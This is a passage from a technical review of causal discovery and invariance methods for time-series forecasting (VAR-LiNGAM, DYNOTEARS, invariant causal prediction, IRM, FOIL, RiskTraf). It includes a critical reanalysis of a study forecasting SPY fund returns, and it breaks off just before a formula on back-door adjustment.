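*Estimation of a Structural Vector Autoregression Model Using Non-Gaussianity* (Hyvärinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2010) showed that the direction of same-period links can be recovered if the noise is not normally distributed. Suppose one coin toss sets $x$ to 1 or −1, another sets $e$ to 1 or −1, and $y = x + e$. A regression of $y$ on $x$ has a weight of 1 and leaves the residual $e$, which is independent of $x$. A regression of $x$ on $y$ has a weight of 0.5 and leaves the residual $(x - e)/2$, which depends on $y$ because it is 0 when $y$ is 2 or −2 but 1 or −1 when $y$ is 0. Only the regression in the true causal direction leaves a residual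 independent of its input. If $x$ and $e$ were normally distributed, both regressions would leave independent residuals, and the data would fit either direction.

VAR-LiNGAM first fits an ordinary autoregression, which predicts every series from the past of all of them. It then applies this reasoning to the residuals to estimate $B_0$, and finally corrects the lagged weights:

$$\hat B_\tau = (I - \hat B_0)\,\hat M_\tau,$$

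where $\hat M_\tau$ contains the weights of the ordinary autoregression and $I$ is the identity matrix. The method assumes linear influences, no hidden common causes and no cycles among the same-period links. Hyvärinen and colleagues expect financial data to meet the condition on the noise because markets alternate between calm and turbulence, which produces more extreme values than a normal distribution. However, Muthu (2026), in *Portfolio Optimisation with Causal Networks*, notes that returns over longer periods come closer to a normal distribution. Monthly returns are therefore less suitable than daily ones.

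The correction of the lagged weights can harm a forecast. Hyvärinen and colleagues give an example in which $x_2$ influences $x_1$ immediately, with a weight of 1, and each series also keeps 0.9 of its own previous value:

$$x_{1,t} = x_{2,t} + 0.9\,x_{1,t-1} + e_{1,t}, \qquad x_{2,t} = 0.9\,x_{2,t-1} + e_{2,t}.$$

An ordinary autoregression gives the previous value of $x_2$ a weight of 0.9 in predicting $x_1$. VAR-LiNGAM correctly removes this lagged link, because the influence is immediate. But a forecaster doesn't know the next value of $x_2$ and has to use the previous one instead. If both noise terms have variance 1, the best forecast from the two previous values has a mean squared error of 2. With only the previous value of $x_1$, the error is about 3.95. VAR-LiNGAM's inventors write that their model is "not intended to reduce prediction errors" and that an ordinary autoregression is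 likely to forecast just as well.

### DYNOTEARS: a sparse graph without cycles

Pamfil, Sriwattanaworachai and colleagues (2020), in *DYNOTEARS*, estimate all the links at once by minimising

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_t \Big\lVert x_t - B_0 x_t - \sum_{\tau \ge 1} B_\tau x_{t-\tau} \Big\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{\tau \ge 0} \lVert B_\tau \rVert_1$$

under the condition that $B_0$ contains no cycles. The first term is the squared error over $n$ observations. $\lVert B_\tau \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights, and the penalty sets weak links to zero, as in neural Granger causality. Lagged links need no such condition because they only run forward in time.

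The number of possible graphs is far too large to search one by one. Zheng, Aragam and colleagues (2018), in *DAGs with NO TEARS*, replaced the search with a smooth equation that holds only for graphs without cycles:

$$\operatorname{tr}\left(e^{B_0 \circ B_0}\right) - d = 0.$$

Here $d$ is the number of series, $B_0 \circ B_0$ contains the squared weights, and the matrix exponential adds up all paths along the arrows. The trace, $\operatorname{tr}$, sums only the paths that return to their starting point. For two series that influence each other with weights $a$ and $b$, the left side equals $2\cosh(ab) - 2$, which is zero only if $a$ or $b$ is zero. Standard optimisation software can handle this condition, and Pamfil and colleagues needed less than four minutes on a laptop for 97 stocks.

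Without the same-period links, the DYNOTEARS problem splits into a separate penalised regression for each series, the *lasso*, which is a common non-causal way to select inputs. In simulations, Pamfil and colleagues found that the lasso mistook some same-period links for lagged ones, a mistake that DYNOTEARS avoids. These mistaken links can still be useful for forecasting, as in the example with $x_1$ and $x_2$.

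The units of the data also matter because, as Muthu explains, the squared-error score tends to point same-period arrows from low-variance series to high-variance ones. Pamfil and colleagues had a different reason for rescaling their stock returns to equal variance. The penalty would otherwise have favored low-variance stocks. Oliveira and colleagues do not mention rescaling their economic indicators, so the units may have affected which inputs DYNOTEARS selected.

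Pamfil and colleagues applied DYNOTEARS to daily stock returns from 2014 to 2019 and found no lagged links, so a forecaster using that graph would have had no inputs. They suggest that this could be evidence for the efficient market hypothesis, which holds that prices already reflect all available information.

### Errors in normal and crisis months

The errors below are in percentage points of monthly return. Root mean squared error (RMSE) weights large errors more heavily than mean absolute error (MAE) does.

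| Selection | MAE, normal | MAE, crisis | Rise | RMSE, normal | RMSE, crisis | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise | 6.22 | 9.74 | 57% | 11.97 | 13.61 | 14% |
| Granger | 3.52 | 4.98 | 41% | 4.84 | 6.93 | 43% |
| DYNOTEARS | 3.39 | 4.80 | 42% | 4.62 | 6.64 | 44% |
| VAR-LiNGAM | 3.19 | 4.52 | 42% | 4.41 | 6.29 | 43% |

Oliveira and colleagues conclude that causal selection is more robust in crises because correlations break down while causal relations persist. Their evidence is that mean absolute error rose more for stepwise selection. But stepwise selection had by far the smallest rise in RMSE.

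Neither percentage is very informative, because the stepwise model was already so inaccurate in normal months. Its mean absolute error was 83% higher than that of DYNOTEARS in normal months and 103% higher in crises, so most of its disadvantage did not depend on crises. These figures contradict Oliveira and colleagues' statement that the methods are about equally accurate in stable periods.

### A forecast of no change

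Researchers usually test a return forecast by comparing it with the average past return. *Estimating the Stochastic Discount Factor from Option Prices* (2026) uses the common measure, the out-of-sample $R^2$, which is positive only if a forecast has a smaller squared error than this benchmark. Oliveira and colleagues do not include this comparison, but their trading results are enough to estimate it.

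In normal months, the fund returned 8.78% a year with a Sharpe ratio of 0.59. The *Sharpe ratio* is the average return, usually after subtracting a risk-free rate, divided by the standard deviation of returns. If the study used annual figures and subtracted no interest, the standard deviation was 14.9% a year, or 4.3% a month. The same calculation gives 6.4% a month in crises. The trading strategies provide a check on these estimates. Each earned the fund's monthly returns with some signs reversed, so they should all imply the same typical size of return. The sizes they imply agree to within about 2%.

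Forecasting a return of zero every month would thus have given an RMSE of about 4.35 in normal months and 6.35 in crises. Forecasting a constant gain of 0.7% instead would change either figure by less than 0.1.

In normal months, the constant forecast beats all four methods. In crises, it beats all except VAR-LiNGAM, whose lead of about 1% is too small to mean much given the rounding in the published figures. Relative to a forecast of zero, DYNOTEARS has an out-of-sample $R^2$ of about −13% in normal months and −9% in crises. The RMSE of the constant forecast also rises by 46% in crises because the market moves more, so a rise of 43% or 44% for the causal methods is what one would expect from forecasts that contain almost no information.

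By this measure, none of the methods has real forecasting skill. The causal methods worsened the forecasts less than stepwise selection did, which is useful, but a forecaster could have avoided the problem by using no inputs.

### Overfitting as the simpler explanation

The size of the stepwise model's errors suggests that it predicted monthly gains and losses much larger than the market's usual moves of 4 or 5 percentage points. If its forecasts were unrelated to the actual returns, their typical size must have been about 11 points to produce an RMSE of 11.97.

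Linear regression does this when it has too many inputs for the available data. If $k$ normally distributed inputs have no relation to the target, and the model learns from $n$ observations, the expected squared error on new data is approximately

$$\sigma^2\left(1 + \frac{k}{n-k-1}\right),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the target. With 100 months of data, five useless inputs raise the RMSE by less than 3%. Fifty raise it by 42%, and 85 make it 2.7 times as large, which is close to the ratio for the stepwise model in normal months. Stepwise selection can do the same damage with fewer inputs because it picks those that happened to fit the training data best. At the end of 2007, the researchers had about 95 months of data and more indicators than months, so many useless inputs would have fitted well by chance.

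The causal methods all limit this problem, but in ways unrelated to causality. DYNOTEARS has its penalty, and the Granger test has a significance threshold. VAR-LiNGAM, the most accurate method in the study, needs more observations than inputs, so the researchers first grouped similar indicators and kept only the one in each group most strongly correlated with returns.

Oliveira and colleagues argue that this filter was not decisive, because DYNOTEARS did almost as well without it. But the penalty in DYNOTEARS can also prevent overfitting. The study did not test a regression on the filtered indicators without VAR-LiNGAM, which would have shown what the filter achieved alone, or a lasso, which would have shown what the penalty achieved alone.

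It is also unclear how the researchers ran the conditional Granger test in the early years. As they define it, the test starts from a regression on all the inputs, which has no unique solution when there are more inputs than months. They mention a filter only for VAR-LiNGAM.

Oliveira and colleagues also cite the stability of the selected inputs as evidence. DYNOTEARS kept selecting similar indicators from month to month, including through the 2007–2008 crisis, while the stepwise selections changed constantly. Its most prominent inputs before and during the crisis were consumer prices, personal consumption and the industrial production of consumer goods, all plausible influences on the market. However, each month's training data differed from the previous month's by a single observation, so frequent changes in the inputs are a sign of noise, but stability may only mean that the method is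 less sensitive to that noise. When DYNOTEARS later added inputs, the researchers attributed this to the greater statistical power of a longer record. That explanation lets them count both stable and changing selections as evidence of causality.

### Profits from the forecasts

Oliveira and colleagues also simulated an investor who buys the fund when the forecast is positive and bets against it when the forecast is negative. The Sharpe ratios were as follows:

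| Strategy | Normal months | Crisis months |
|---|---|---|
| Always holding the fund | 0.59 | −0.25 |
| Stepwise | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Granger | 0.67 | 1.12 |
| DYNOTEARS | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| VAR-LiNGAM | 0.63 | 0.41 |

In crises, two of the three causal methods did worse than stepwise selection. The stepwise strategy's Sharpe ratio fell only from 0.58 to 0.50 in crises, and its average return rose from 8.65% to 10.80% a year, although the researchers conclude that it deteriorated significantly. VAR-LiNGAM's Sharpe ratio fell more.

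The stepwise model could have the worst errors and still trade reasonably well because the strategy uses only the sign of the forecast. This again suggests its forecasts were far too large. Shrinking them toward zero would have removed much of the error without changing any trades.

The Granger strategy did best even though its forecasts had larger errors than those of the other causal methods. Its Sharpe ratio of 1.12 is hard to interpret. If the crises lasted four or five years in total, the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is about 0.5, so 1.12 is a little more than two standard errors above zero. It is also the highest of several strategies' ratios, which makes it more likely that luck contributed. The differences between 0.38, 0.41 and 0.50 are much smaller than the standard error.

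### Later and stronger comparisons

Research on stock forecasting gives little reason to expect these indicators to predict returns. Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024), in *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, reexamined 29 predictors from recent papers. More than a third were no longer significant even in the data used to fit the models, and half of the rest forecast poorly on other data. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026) cites a finding by Denk and Löffler that combined forecasts beat the historical average from 1965 to 1993 but not from 1994 to 2022, which includes the whole SPY study period.

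Nobody seems to have repeated the SPY comparison with a lasso. In a related task, Schwarzinger (2025), in *Integrating causal discovery and machine learning for enhanced financial forecasting*, used NTS-NOTEARS, a method from the same family as DYNOTEARS, to choose inputs for a recurrent neural network that forecast closing prices of the NASDAQ-100 index. He reports that the network was more accurate with these inputs than with inputs selected by correlation. But prices behave much like random walks, so the forecast to beat is the latest price, and doing better than correlation-based selection doesn't show that a model can beat it.

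VAR-LiNGAM did poorly in a simulation in *Causal Lag Structure Discovery in Confounded Time Series via Orthogonalized Adaptive Estimation* (Tan, Zanoria and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author with the SPY study. The simulated series had measured confounders with nonlinear effects, and their lagged links changed over time. Of the links VAR-LiNGAM reported, 18.7% were false, compared with 12.9% for an ordinary autoregression and 4.5% for PCMCI. The paper's own method, which first removes the confounders' nonlinear effects, had a rate of 4.7% and forecast better than all three.

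Muthu's study has controls that the SPY study lacks, although it is about dividing money among stocks rather than forecasting them. It covers 99 large American companies from 2007 to 2024. The standard method, hierarchical risk parity, groups stocks by their correlations and gives less money to riskier groups. Muthu replaced the correlations with DYNOTEARS graphs estimated from the past nine months to two years of data. The version that used the full graph changed the Sharpe ratio by between −0.017 and +0.013, depending on the length of the data window, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

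Muthu then separated information about which stocks are linked from information about the direction of the links. Using the links alone slightly lowered the Sharpe ratio at every window length, and adding the directions raised it again. But a network of partial correlations with about as many links had much the same effect as the causal links, and removing the market's overall movement from the data, without any graph, reproduced the gain from the directions. With VAR-LiNGAM graphs, the directions brought no systematic gain. In a further test, the full DYNOTEARS graph did better than correlations at every window length, but the test covered only 19 months from 2025 and 2026.

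The study also offers some evidence on how well DYNOTEARS finds the direction of links between stocks and the wider economy. Muthu included 33 economic and financial series, such as interest rates, commodity prices and exchange rates, and prohibited arrows from stocks to these series. Without the prohibition, 36% to 48% of the total weight of the links between the two groups ran from stocks to the economic series. Muthu considers such links implausible, but some may be real, since the series include measures of market volatility, which can react to stock prices within a day. Either way, a forecaster who uses DYNOTEARS to find the economic causes of stock returns needs to decide many of the directions beforehand.

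## Changing regimes: searching for relations that hold in every period

Changes in conditions, such as the crises that made stock returns harder to forecast, can also be evidence about causes. In the earlier example, two rivers are fed by the same unmeasured rain, and the first predicts the second with a weight of 0.8 but does not influence it. Records from unchanging conditions can't show this lack of influence. If a stormier period raises the variance of daily rainfall from 1 to 4, the best weight on the first river rises to $4/4.25$, or 0.94, because noise now makes up a smaller share of that river's variation. The weight would have stayed at 0.8 if the first river influenced the second.

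### Testing every subset of inputs

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this reasoning into a procedure called *invariant causal prediction*. It needs data from at least two environments, such as a calm and a stormy period, and works as follows:

1. Choose a subset of the candidate inputs and regress the target on it.
2. Test whether the weights and the error variance are the same in all environments. Accept the subset if the test finds no difference.
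3. Repeat this for every subset, including the empty one.
4. Return only the inputs that belong to all the accepted subsets.

One version of the test fits the regression to all environments except one and checks whether its errors in the remaining environment are larger than chance would explain. A faster version fits one regression to all the data and compares the mean and variance of its errors across environments.

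Suppose that somebody now installs an exact rain gauge in the hills, so that both the rain and the first river are candidates for predicting the second river. With unlimited data, the tests give these results:

| Subset | Weights, calm period | Weights, stormy period | Error variance, calm | Error variance, stormy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | none | 1.25 | 4.25 | rejected |
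| First river | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.49 | rejected |
| Rain | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | accepted |
| Both | rain 1, river 0 | rain 1, river 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | accepted |

Rain is the only input in both accepted subsets, so the procedure returns rain.

The procedure comes with a guarantee. Let $S^*$ be the set of direct causes and $\hat S$ the set that the procedure returns. If the relation between the target and its direct causes is the same in every environment, and each test has a false rejection rate of at most $\alpha$, then

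$$P(\hat S \subseteq S^*) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

The guarantee depends only on whether $S^*$ passes its test, which it does with probability at least $1-\alpha$. When it passes, the procedure can't return anything outside $S^*$, because it returns only inputs that all accepted subsets share. Errors in the other tests may affect how many of the true causes it finds, but they can't add a false one, so the guarantee holds however many subsets are tested.

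The procedure's answer is often incomplete or empty. With 100 days of data from each period, a test at the 5% level would detect the change in the first river's weight only about half the time. When the test misses the change, the procedure accepts the first river alone as well as rain alone. These two subsets have no input in common, so the procedure returns nothing, even though rain is a direct cause. It also returns nothing if all the data come from one environment, because the empty subset then passes.

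For forecasting, the last step is stricter than necessary. Every accepted subset had a stable relation with the target in the training data, and the worst-case result of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues applies to any such subset if that relation stays stable. A forecaster could use the accepted subset with the smallest error, but would give up the guarantee about causes.

Peters and colleagues compared their procedure with six alternatives in 100 simulated settings. With a target error rate of 5%, it returned a false cause in no more than about 5% of data sets, while the rate for the other methods reached 40% or more. But it was best at finding the exact set of causes in only 23 settings, compared with 54 for LiNGAM, the method on which VAR-LiNGAM is based.

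The number of subsets doubles with each candidate input added. Twenty candidates have about a million subsets, and the 214 in the Atlantic hurricane study have far too many to test. Peters and colleagues suggest limiting the size of the subsets or first shortening the list with a lasso. If a lasso is used, the guarantee also depends on it keeping all the causes.

*Causally-Guided Diffusion for Stable Feature Selection* (Malarkkan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the full search by sampling promising subsets of inputs for tabular data. The method favors subsets whose error is low on average and varies little between environments. However, it measures these errors with a separate model for each environment. If an input raises the target in one environment and lowers it equally in another, both models can be equally accurate, which makes the input seem stable. The method also uses scores based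 on invariant causal prediction, which may catch some of these cases.

### Time order instead of labelled periods

Most time series do not come divided into environments. A forecaster could estimate when conditions changed and treat the periods between changes as environments, but Pfister and colleagues warn that this can invalidate the guarantee or make the tests less powerful. Their sequential version uses many possible divisions at once.

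For each subset of inputs, the method fits one regression to the whole record. It then splits the record into blocks at a grid of possible change points and checks whether the weights or the error variance differ between blocks. With so many comparisons, some differences will be large by chance. To find out how large, the method repeats the calculation many times with simulated random noise in place of the regression's errors. It rejects the subset if the real difference exceeds 95% of the simulated ones.

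Checking only for changes in the size of the errors can miss a change in how an input affects the target. Suppose a one-unit increase in an input raises the target by one unit in the first half of a record and lowers it by one unit in the second half. A regression on the whole record gives the input a weight of about zero, and its errors are about the same size in both halves. The change shows up only when the researcher relates the errors to the input within each half.

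In simulations, the method lost only a little power compared with knowing the true change points. In series that depend on their own past, a shock at a single point in time could be enough to reveal the causes.

Pfister and colleagues account for dependence on the past by including the lagged values of all series in every regression, and they search only for causes that act within the same time step. A forecaster doesn't yet know the values of those causes, so they would have to search among the lagged values instead.

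They applied their method to monetary policy, looking for same-month causes of changes in the exchange rate between the euro and the Swiss franc in data from January 1999 to January 2017. Six of the nine candidates described the policy of the Swiss National Bank, such as short-term interest rates and the composition of its assets. The others were Swiss GDP, euro-area GDP and Swiss inflation. The regression weights were fairly stable over time, so only tests for changes in the error variance could find anything. With four lags, three of the five tests identified two causes at the 5% level, Swiss GDP and the share of foreign currency investments in the bank's assets.

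Pfister and colleagues consider both plausible, since the bank buys foreign currency to weaken the franc. But there is also an arithmetic explanation. They measured Swiss GDP in euros, converted at the monthly exchange rate, so it rises automatically when the franc does. Foreign investments are worth more in francs when the franc falls, which increases their share of the bank's assets. In both cases the target influences the input.

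The guarantee rules out such inputs only if the target's own mechanism did not change. From September 2011 to January 2015, however, the Swiss National Bank was committed to keeping the euro above 1.20 francs, which probably changed how the exchange rate responded to other influences. The study illustrates the method and includes no forecasts.

Kim's undergraduate thesis, *Forecasting Nonstationary Time Series with Causal Invariance* (2024), used the sequential method for forecasting. The method forecast simulated series more accurately than ordinary regression at various sample sizes, strengths of influence and noise levels. The simulations changed the distribution of the inputs but kept the target's mechanism the same, so they met the method's main assumption.

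### Learning stable features

Choosing among inputs works only if some of them have a stable relation with the target. If a combination of many inputs has the stable relation instead, a neural network could learn to calculate that combination. In 2019 Arjovsky and colleagues proposed *invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) for this purpose.

IRM splits a model into two parts. The first, $\Phi$, turns the inputs into features, and the second, $\beta$, makes a prediction from these features. Let $R^e(\Phi,\beta)$ be the model's expected error in environment $e$, and let $E$ be the number of environments. IRM solves

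$$\min_{\Phi,\beta} \frac{1}{E}\sum_e R^e(\Phi,\beta) \quad \text{such that } \beta \text{ minimises } R^e(\Phi,\cdot) \text{ for every } e.$$

The condition requires the same final step to be best in every environment. Features that included the first river's level but not the rain would violate it, because the best final step would differ between calm and stormy periods.

This problem is hard to solve directly, so in practice IRM minimises

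$$\frac{1}{E}\sum_e \left[ R^e(\Phi,\beta) + \lambda \left\lVert \nabla_\beta R^e(\Phi,\beta) \right\rVert^2 \right].$$

The gradient $\nabla_\beta R^e$ measures how much a small change in $\beta$ would alter the error in environment $e$. It is zero when $\beta$ is the best choice for that environment. The strength of the penalty is set by $\lambda$.

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out when this fails. They studied classification with unlimited data, in which some hidden features have a stable relation with the label and $d_e$ others have a relation that varies with the environment. If the observed data are a linear function of these features, IRM finds the best stable predictor when the number of environments, $E$, is greater than $d_e$. Otherwise, it relies on unstable features, because some combination of them will happen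 to have the same relation with the label in all the observed environments. Using this combination can even give a lower training error than the best stable predictor. Ten years of data treated as ten environments would therefore be enough for at most nine unstable features.

The result for nonlinear data is worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that nearly minimises the penalised error and behaves almost exactly like the best stable predictor on the training data. But in environments sufficiently different from those in training, it behaves like an ordinary model on nearly all inputs, and it is almost always wrong if the unstable relations reverse.

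*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) gives an example in which two environments are enough to identify the stable predictors, but the practical, penalised version of invariant risk minimisation still fails because its criterion for stability differs from the intended one.

A common alternative, VREx (risk extrapolation), penalises the variance of the error across environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that it has the same weaknesses. It can also penalise a perfect forecaster if some periods are inherently harder to predict. Suppose the unavoidable squared error is 1 in calm periods and 4 in crises. With a penalty weight of 1, a perfect model scores 4.75, the sum of its average error (2.5) and the variance (2.25). A model with an error of 2 in calm periods and 4 in crises scores 4, the sum of 3 and 1. VREx minimises this score, so it selects the second model,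 which is worse in calm periods and no better in crises.

### FOIL: inferring the environments

*Time-Series Forecasting for Out-of-Distribution Generalization Using Invariant Learning* (Liu, Kamarthi and colleagues, 2024) adapted these ideas to forecasting. Its method, FOIL, addresses two problems. Important influences on the target are often missing from the data, and the environments are unlabelled.

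For the first problem, they assume that missing influences shift and stretch the target by the same amounts throughout a forecast window. If an epidemic doubles all of next month's case numbers, for example, the shape of the curve stays the same. FOIL therefore compares the shapes of the forecast $\hat Y$ and the outcome $Y$ over the $h$ steps of the window:

$$\ell_{\text{shape}} = \frac{1}{h}\sum_{j=1}^{h}\left(\frac{\hat Y_j - \mu(\hat Y)}{\sigma(\hat Y)} - \frac{Y_j - \mu(Y)}{\sigma(Y)}\right)^2.$$

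Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation within the window. A forecast of 1, 2, 3 has no shape error if the outcome is 10, 12, 14. Because a useful forecast also needs the right level, training minimises

$$\operatorname{mean}_e R^e_{\text{shape}} + \lambda_1 R + \lambda_2 \operatorname{Var}_e\left(R^e_{\text{shape}}\right),$$

where $R$ is the ordinary error and the last term is the VREx penalty applied to the shape error.

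To infer the environments, FOIL gives the network a separate output layer for each one and repeats three steps:

1. Train each output layer on the windows currently assigned to its environment.
2. Reassign every window to the layer that forecasts it best.
3. Change each window's label to the most common label among its neighbors in time.

FOIL alternates between inferring environments and training the shared part of the network to reduce the differences between them. It uses the environments only to split the training data. Unlike models that treat the environment as a variable, it makes the final forecast from a single output layer, without using the environments.

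The second step uses the actual outcome to assign each window to an environment. Peters and colleagues rule this out for their own procedure, because such a split can make a true causal relation look unstable. Suppose a target equals its cause plus 1 or −1, depending on a coin toss. Sorting the observations by which of two regressions fits them better could put all the heads in one environment and all the tails in the other. The target's relation to its cause would then differ between the two environments, although the mechanism is the same in both.

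The vote among neighbors limits this problem, since random noise rarely persists from one window to the next. When Liu and colleagues removed the vote but kept the inferred environments, the forecasts were worse on every data set than when they used no environments.

Of the two environments inferred from influenza data, one consisted mainly of winter weeks and the other of summer weeks. The 2009 pandemic period contributed more to the winter environment. The groups are sensible, but a calendar would have provided most of the same information.

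### How much of the gain comes from invariance?

Liu and colleagues tested FOIL with three neural networks on daily exchange rates, weekly rates of influenza-like illness and hourly temperatures of two electricity transformers. The table shows how much FOIL reduced the mean squared error, averaged over six forecast lengths.

| Data | Informer | Crossformer | PatchTST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rates | 81% | 62% | 31% |
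| Influenza-like illness | 76% | 80% | 27% |
| Transformer 1 | 85% | 73% | 10% |
| Transformer 2 | 78% | 60% | 11% |

These reductions are very large, but a simpler method achieves most of them. *Reversible instance normalisation* (RevIN) subtracts the mean of the recent history from the inputs and divides by its standard deviation, then reverses both operations on the forecast, so the forecast starts from the series' current level. RevIN uses no environments and doesn't look for stable relations. Liu and colleagues compared it with FOIL and other methods, using Informer as the forecasting model. The figures are mean squared errors at one forecast length.

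| Method | Exchange rates | Influenza | Transformer 1 | Transformer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informer alone | 0.782 | 3.974 | 0.965 | 3.070 |
| IRM | 0.716 | 3.608 | 0.495 | 2.910 |
| VREx | 0.781 | 3.671 | 0.874 | 3.238 |
| RevIN | 0.169 | 1.350 | 0.108 | 0.236 |
| FOIL | 0.136 | 1.047 | 0.088 | 0.210 |

RevIN accounts for 90% to 99% of FOIL's improvement over Informer alone. This helps explain why FOIL improved PatchTST least, since PatchTST already includes a similar normalisation. FOIL's error was still 11% to 22% lower than RevIN's, but the comparison of shapes mattered most. Removing it hurt the forecasts much more than removing the environments did.

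IRM and VREx helped little, except for IRM on the first transformer. Poor environments may explain the weak results. For the methods that need environment labels, Liu and colleagues just cut the training data into two to ten periods of equal length.

A later comparison is less favorable to FOIL. Zhao, Liu and Prakash (2025), in *Tackling Time-Series Forecasting Generalization via Mitigating Concept Drift*, tested it with Crossformer on the same four data sets, averaging over several forecast lengths. FOIL's error was 10% lower than RevIN's for influenza, 5% lower for the first transformer, about the same for the second, and 5% higher for exchange rates. All three authors also worked on FOIL and were presenting a new method, ShifTS, so the comparison is not independent.

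ShifTS combines RevIN with a different way of finding stable relations. Zhao and colleagues argue that past inputs often contain too little information because the target also depends on the inputs' values during the forecast period. During training, ShifTS therefore assigns weights to stretches of both past and future inputs and drops those with low weights. The network learns to predict the weighted combination from past data and uses this prediction in its forecast. Its error was 18% below RevIN's for influenza, 11% and 5% below for the transformers, and 1% below for exchange rates.

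Zhao and colleagues treat the stretches with high weights as invariant. But ShifTS learns one set of weights for the whole training period and never compares separate periods, so an input that is very useful for only half of the training period could still receive a high weight.

### Environments from measured conditions

Wang and Liu (2026), in *RiskTraf*, infer environments without using the outcome. They forecast how many vehicles will pass road sensors in four California districts over the next hour. Their environments are four levels of congestion, which they calculate from the past hour's speeds and from occupancy, the share of time vehicles were over the sensors.

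RiskTraf leaves a trained network unchanged and adds a small correction to its forecasts. The correction is trained with a penalty on differences in error between the four levels, and with additional penalties if the error rises with congestion. It reduced the mean absolute error for all 12 networks in all four districts, including by 3% to 6% for STDN, the most accurate network.

Wang and Liu also compared RiskTraf with four other methods for robust forecasting. RiskTraf with STDN had the lowest error in every district, but STDN alone had a lower mean absolute error than all four. Roughly half of RiskTraf's lead therefore came from the choice of network.

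How the environments were defined had a surprisingly large effect. For a network called Graph WaveNet, the error in the first district was 19.65 without the correction and 17.43 with it. The error was 19.52 when the environments ignored both speed and occupancy, and 19.50 when they used only occupancy. It is hard to see why occupancy alone helped so little, since high occupancy and low speed usually occur together.

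The correction also learns separate characteristics for each sensor, which could improve forecasts even without the penalty for instability. Training the same correction without the penalty would show how much of the gain comes from stability across congestion levels. The study also did not test the networks in unfamiliar conditions, because they had already learned from both free-flowing and congested traffic.

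### When the target's mechanism changes

If the target's own mechanism changes between environments, its direct causes no longer have a stable relation with it. Invariant causal prediction will then usually reject every subset of candidate inputs and return nothing, as it did when Oliveira and colleagues tried it on the monthly returns of the SPY fund. This avoids naming false causes, but it leaves the forecaster without inputs. Another subset may also pass by coincidence. Peters and colleagues show that, under some assumptions, the procedure will still return only direct or indirect causes in that case, apart from its usual error rate.

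They also suggest allowing for a few exceptions. If the mechanism may have changed in up to two of 20 environments, the procedure could accept a subset that is stable in at least 18 of them. The true causes can then pass, but more unstable subsets can pass too, which makes an empty answer more likely.

IRM and FOIL always produce a forecast, so they give no such warning. FOIL compares shapes, so changes in level and scale don't distort the training, but this doesn't help the model predict the new level. RevIN estimates that level from the recent past, which works if the change has already happened and lasts. Neither method can predict a new kind of response, such as people using less heating at a given temperature because energy has become expensive.

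### When the past contains too few kinds of shift

Even when the mechanism is stable, past periods must differ enough to reveal the causes. Peters and colleagues prove that, for linear systems with no hidden variables and unlimited data, their procedure finds all direct causes if each input was disturbed on its own in at least one environment. A single new environment can also be enough if it changes the random variation of all inputs at once, by independent amounts. Disturbing an effect of the target only rules out that variable as a cause, and disturbing a variable unrelated to all the others gives no information about the causes.

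Dividing the same record into more periods therefore helps only if the new division separates conditions that differed. In one district, Wang and Liu found that three congestion levels worked better than four, although they kept four for their main tests. In the river example, dividing a period of constant rainfall variance into ten parts would still give the first river a weight of 0.8 in each part, so a forecaster still couldn't tell what would happen if somebody built a dam.

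The influenza data contain an unfamiliar shift of this kind, because only the test period includes the COVID-19 pandemic. Liu and colleagues say that FOIL improved forecasts most on these data and attribute this to the pandemic. But in their results, the improvement was largest on influenza for only one of the three networks, Crossformer. They also do not report errors for the pandemic separately, so it is unclear whether FOIL helped more during the pandemic than in ordinary flu seasons.

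## Traffic and air quality: modelling the hidden environment

An input whose relation with the target changes can still be very useful while conditions stay the same. Methods that search for stable relations discard such inputs. The alternative is to keep them and model the conditions that the relation depends on. Most research on this alternative concerns road traffic and air pollution, where the inputs are past readings from a network of sensors. Conditions such as weather, holidays and accidents can affect many of these sensors at once.

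### Conditions that somebody has measured

The simplest way to model a condition is to measure it and add it as an input. Still air, for example, lets pollution build up, so it raises pollution both today and tomorrow. A model that receives only past pollution levels will attribute part of this effect to them, and its forecasts will be too high when the wind picks up. If the model also receives wind speed, it can learn how today's pollution relates to tomorrow's at a given wind speed.

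Adding wind speed blocks a *back-door path*, a route between input and target that begins with an arrow into the input. Here the path runs from today's pollution back to still air and then to tomorrow's pollution. *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions* proves that an ideal forecaster's response to a change in an input equals the input's causal effect plus a confounding term, which disappears if the model's other information blocks every back-door path.

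Calendar variables are easy to obtain and surprisingly effective. *A Critical Audit of Spatiotemporal Forecasting Benchmark Datasets and Models* (2026) cites STID, a simple network that learns a set of numbers for each sensor, each time of day and each day of the week. STID is competitive with networks that pass information between neighboring sensors, even though it doesn't do so itself.

For air quality, the obvious addition is weather. *Causal Learning Meet Covariates* (2025) presents CauAir, a model for 1,341 monitoring stations across China with eight years of hourly data. It receives past weather and also weather forecasts for the hours ahead. The paper calls this causal learning, but the model learns the links between weather and pollution by ordinary training, without testing whether they are causal. Its theoretical argument is that adding weather $Z$ to past pollution $X$ cannot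 reduce the available information about future pollution $Y$:

$$I(Y; X, Z) \ge I(Y; X).$$

This is true of any input, including searches for basketball. The paper also states that the forecast contains at least as much information about the outcome as the inputs do. It can contain at most as much, because the model computes the forecast from the inputs.

Other models represent the effects of weather in more detail. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Spatiotemporal Causal Decoupling Model for Air Quality Forecasting*, explicitly model uncertainty about future weather and report a relative improvement of over 20% on one dataset. *A Causality-Aware Spatiotemporal Model for Multi-Region and Multi-Pollutant Air Quality Forecasting* (2025) estimates that the effects of weather differ between cities and arrive with different delays. For traffic, *WED-Net* (2026) uses one branch of its network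 for ordinary traffic patterns and another for the effects of weather.

### Averaging over environments

A forecaster can't add a condition that nobody has measured. Several models for traffic and air quality therefore refer to *back-door adjustment*, a formula for the effect of an input when an environment $E$ influences both the input and the target:

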